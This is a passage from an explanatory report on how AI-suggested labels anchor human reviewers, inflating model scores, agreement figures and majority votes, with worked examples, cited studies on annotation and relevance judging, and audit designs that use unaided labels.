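| Decide-first, teaching (Yan) | 16 fewer per 100 wrong recommendations, 1 more per 100 right ones | Unknown | Depends on the machine's accuracy |

Of the experiments in the table, only the teaching experiment showed a clear improvement in final answers. To work out when that improvement would justify the extra time, suppose that deciding first adds 25 seconds per item, as in the invented example, or about 42 minutes per 100 items.

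| Share of wrong suggestions | Net errors prevented per 100 items | Minutes per error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 5.2 | 8 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 17 |
| 5% | –0.1 | No gain |

The machine in the earlier referral example was wrong on 36% of the items it sent to people and on 8% of all items. A company with such a machine would get far more from having reviewers decide first if they did so only on the referred items. At a wage of $36 an hour, preventing each error there would cost about $5, which a hospital would gladly pay but a company that sorts customer messages might not. These figures are rough, because they apply student teachers' behaviour to other work and because the true loss of accuracy when the machine's suggestion is right could be much larger than the estimated one point in 100. If that loss were about 12 points, the upper end of its confidence interval, deciding first would do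 more harm than good even on the referred items.

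## Using assisted labels as ground truth

Companies and researchers often treat reviewers' labels as *ground truth*, the answers they assume to be right, and use them to score a model or train a new one. If the reviewers saw a model's suggestions, the ground truth may contain that model's errors.

### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

In the first invented example, a machine was right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no items. Its reviewers missed 60 of its 100 errors and changed 45 of its right answers. If the company scores the machine against the reviewers' final labels, it appears to be right on 915 items, because the 60 missed errors count as right and the 45 changed answers count as wrong.

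Scored against unaided labels, the same machine appears to be right on only 805 items. Most of the unaided reviewers' mistakes (135 of 175) fall on items the machine got right, so each of these counts as an error by the machine. Unaided labels can therefore make a good machine look worse than it is. But a manager who switched from unaided to assisted labels would see the score rise by 11 points even though the machine hadn't changed.

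Counting how many suggestions reviewers change has the same weakness. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool that helps experts judge the risk of bias in clinical trials. The paper acknowledges that seeing the tool's answers probably influenced the experts whose answers the researchers used to evaluate the tool.

A model trained on the final labels may learn to repeat the 60 errors, and a better model scored against those labels will lose points for correct answers where the labels are wrong. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) makes a similar argument about search engines, which researchers test against lists of relevant documents. For a typical test, about six people at NIST, the American standards institute, judge documents for two to four weeks. A language model could save that labor, but a search engine that finds a relevant document the model overlooked would get no credit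 for it, so no search engine could score higher than the model.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) simulated what happens when developers build the judge that will score a search system into the system itself. It reordered the results of entries to a search competition using labels from UMBRELA, a judge based on a language model, and then scored them with the same labels. The scores were much higher than those based on human judgements. Among the top 60 entries, the two methods ranked 18% of pairs in opposite order. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) mentions a real entry with such a judge built in. The entry scored 0.81 with the language model's labels and 0.63 with people's. No person checked the model's labels in these cases, so reviewers who catch some of the errors should reduce the inflation.

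### Why more reviewers don't remove shared errors

A common way to improve labels is to have several people judge each item and take the majority answer. This works when they make different mistakes. In the invented example, unaided reviewers are wrong on 40% of the items the machine gets wrong, and assisted reviewers on 60%. If each reviewer decides independently, the majority is wrong this often on those items:

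| Reviewers per item | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |

Voting favours whichever answer most reviewers tend to give. If a suggestion misleads more than half of them, adding more reviewers makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Suggestions can also change the kind of error people make. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010), two annotators marked the part of speech of every word in 50 English sentences, then later labelled the same sentences again by correcting a program's output. On the 25 sentences where they corrected the best program, which was 96.4% accurate, the weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1%. The stronger annotator's accuracy hardly changed (98.4% and 98.2%).

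The stronger annotator, however, made different kinds of errors with the program than without it. The unaided errors were scattered. With the program, this annotator labelled four past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program made regularly and the annotator had made at most once unaided. Four errors are weak evidence, but a repeated error can teach a new model a wrong rule, whereas scattered errors give it contradictory examples.

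*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested how such errors affect scores in a larger experiment. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences by learners of English, marking each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. One student labelled each sentence from scratch and a second corrected the result. Two others corrected the output of two programs, Turbo and RBG, without knowing where it came from. The researchers then scored both programs against the three sets of labels. The table shows how often each program matched each set on both the word and the relation.

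| | People's labels | Labels corrected from Turbo | Labels corrected from RBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 84.9% | 87.9% |

The two programs scored equally well against labels people made without suggestions, but each beat the other by three or four points against labels corrected from its own output. A company using the corrected labels to choose between them would have picked whichever program had supplied the suggestions. Each program also scored two or three points higher against labels corrected from the other's output than against the unassisted labels. Taking suggestions from one model and testing another therefore reduces this bias but may not remove it, because models can share errors.

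### Labels for conversations about vaccines

Schroeder and colleagues tested whether language models benefit in the same way on a subjective task. They used quotes from recorded conversations among New York residents about COVID-19 and vaccination, and among Boston residents about local problems before an election. Annotators recruited online chose from 20 labels for the New York quotes, such as "family and friends" as an influence on health decisions, and from 41 for the Boston quotes.

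Five people labelled each of 200 quotes per city, and a label counted as ground truth if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of suggested labels, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or a form with the suggested labels already highlighted. The suggestions came from GPT-4 or, in one New York group, from Llama 3.1, Meta's open model. The published paper reports 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, while Schroeder and colleagues' preprint, the source of the detailed figures below, reports 410 annotators.

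| Conversations | Suggestions | Seconds per quote |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, list | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, list marked as AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama, list | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, list | 84.4 |

No form of suggestion saved time. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were for every quote, which may account for some of the extra seconds they took.

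The New York annotators who saw suggestions said they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers. But they failed simple test questions about as often as annotators who saw none, so their confidence is weak evidence that their labels were better. Nearly everyone had agreed on the answers to these test questions beforehand, so the questions could not detect subtler misunderstandings.

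Suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The share of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes that a majority of annotators chose was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

To see how this affected the models' scores, the researchers calculated F1, which combines two measures:

Precision = model's labels that are in the ground truth ÷ all the model's labels

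Recall = model's labels that are in the ground truth ÷ all labels in the ground truth

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 on the New York quotes was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels made with its list of suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The models' own labels were identical in both calculations, so the entire increase came from the change in ground truth. GPT-4's largest gain was on "health education and support", from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for discussions of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81. The figures for single labels are rough because the unaided majority found "health education and support" in only 13 quotes, and some other labels in only four.

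The unaided labels may also understate how good the models were. Annotators' agreement on this task was low to moderate in an earlier test, so a majority of three out of five will sometimes occur by chance. Still, GPT-4's score depended heavily on whether annotators had seen its answers, and a reader who knew only the 0.79 score couldn't tell how much of it came from showing them those answers.

The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which people had based their decision on data, making this the least common of three personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19, making it as common as the wish to get back to normal.

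### Agreement between reviewers who saw the same suggestion

Researchers often report how closely their annotators agree as evidence that the labels are reliable. They reason that people working separately are unlikely to agree so often unless they have understood the items correctly. But annotators who see the same suggestion can also agree because they both accept it. In the earlier referral example, suggestions raise agreement between two reviewers from 66% to 77%, although their accuracy falls slightly.

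In *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, a model outlined air-filled spaces in the skull. The paper measures the overlap between two outlines with the Dice score, which uses the same formula as F1 and is 1 when the outlines are identical. For the sphenoid sinus, a space behind the nose, the model's outlines overlapped less with those of two experts working unaided (0.85 and 0.83) than the experts' outlines did with each other (0.91), and the model tended to outline too little.

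When the experts instead corrected the model's outline, it scored 0.94 and 0.93 against their corrected versions. Someone who saw only these scores might think the model was as good as an expert. The two comparisons used different numbers of scans, but the researchers also recognised that starting from the same outline could anchor both experts. They treated the unaided comparison as the main test.

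*AI-based MRI auto-segmentation of brain tumor in rodents, a multicenter study* found a similar rise in agreement. Observers' outlines overlapped by 0.875 when drawn by hand and by 0.966 when the observers started from a model's outline. This helps laboratories that need consistent measurements of tumour growth, but consistent outlines can still leave out part of the tumour.

One small test found little inflation in agreement. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 texts, and their agreement with each other and with the model was between 70% and 80%. Hiding the model's labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. A test this small is weak evidence that suggestions are harmless, but it suggests that the inflation varies between tasks.

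### Telling improvement from drift

People sometimes move towards a model's answers because those answers are better, which is a possible defence of assisted labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who were shown suggestions labelled posts more accurately and agreed with each other more, and they corrected many of the suggestions.

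Suggestions are especially likely to help when people overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators had marked what texts reveal about their writers. On a set of texts chosen for disagreements, the labels they assigned were usually right (precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes), but they often missed about half of the cases (recall was about 0.5). A language model found some of the missed cases, including an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The share missed across all the texts is probably smaller, because a set chosen for disagreements will contain more omissions than usual. The vaccine annotators, who had 20 labels to remember, may have overlooked some too.

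Higher agreement with the model is what we would expect both from improvement and from *drift*, in which people move towards the model's answers whether or not they are right. Other tests can separate the two:

| Test | Expected if labels improve | Expected if labels drift |
|---|---|---|
| Include suggestions known to be wrong | Reviewers reject most of them | Reviewers accept many that unaided reviewers would not have chosen |
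| Use two models that make different errors | Both groups of reviewers reach the same answers | Each group moves towards its own model |
| Have an expert compare assisted and unaided labels without knowing which is which | The expert prefers the assisted labels | The expert has no preference or prefers the unaided ones |

The experiment by Berzak and colleagues included the last two tests. Each set of corrected labels shifted towards the output of the program it started from, and judges who didn't know the source preferred labels people had made without suggestions in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the program and the type of label. This comparison somewhat favours the labels made without suggestions, because two students had worked on each of those and only one on each corrected set. Fort and Sagot describe a 1993 study of part-of-speech labels by Marcus and colleagues in which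 the error rate was about 50% higher when people worked from scratch than when they corrected a program's output. A company that can afford only one person per item may therefore get better labels with suggestions, even if the labels shift somewhat towards the program's output.

Judges most disliked errors that only one program had made. They preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time when a student had approved an answer given by only one of the two programs, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both programs had given the same answer. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that people review only the items on which several programs agree and label the rest from scratch. This would save time but leave in place the errors that the programs share, and those errors would raise the scores of similar models.

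### An audit with unaided labels

A company can measure how suggestions affect its labels by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of items. The same reviewers should label these items under the same instructions, with the items mixed into their ordinary work. The company still runs the model on the sample, so it can compare the hidden answers with the reviewers' labels. If it picked the items by hand or audited only the difficult ones, agreement could differ between the sample and the other items for reasons unrelated to the suggestions.

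Suppose reviewers agree with the model on 80% of 400 unaided items and 88% of 400 assisted ones, a difference of eight percentage points. Its uncertainty is

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 400 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.05

The suggestions therefore probably raised agreement by 3 to 13 points. If the items are yes-or-no questions and the suggestions only ever moved reviewers towards the model's answers, accuracy could have risen or fallen by up to 8 points.

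To find out whether the suggestions make labels more or less accurate, an expert could label all 800 items without seeing the suggestions or the reviewers' labels. If 84% of the unaided labels and 87% of the assisted ones were right, the margin of error would again be about five points, so the three-point difference could be due to chance. An audit large enough to detect that suggestions influence reviewers may therefore be too small to show whether that influence improves or reduces accuracy.

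A more efficient design has two groups of reviewers label the same 400 items, one with suggestions and one without. The expert then needs to judge only the items where the two labels differ, because matching labels can't contribute to a difference in accuracy.

In the earlier timing example, a reviewer took 20.5 seconds longer per item without suggestions, so 400 unaided labels would take an extra 2.3 hours and cost about $82 more at $36 an hour. The company can also score its models against the unaided labels, and train on the larger assisted set if those labels prove accurate enough in the audit. Unaided labels still contain human mistakes, so precise scores require several unaided reviewers per item and, where there is one right answer, someone to settle their disagreements.

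Reviewers who have worked with a model for months may have started to label the way it does, so some of the unaided labels should come from people who have never seen its suggestions.

Another arrangement lets the model remove some items but hides its judgements on the rest from reviewers. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) included this among four ways of judging search results, alongside fully manual work, correction of the model's labels and full automation. Reviewers can't copy the model's answers, but nobody checks what it removed, so the audit would have to include a random sample of the removed passages.

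As with the coverage of prediction sets, an overall average can hide a serious problem in one group. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) warns that a language model's errors may be related to what a researcher wants to study. If a model overlooks complaints in Portuguese more often than in English, and reviewers accept its labels, Portuguese-speaking customers will appear more satisfied than they are. Labelling more messages this way would make the false difference look more certain. The company should therefore compare assisted and unaided labels separately for each language.
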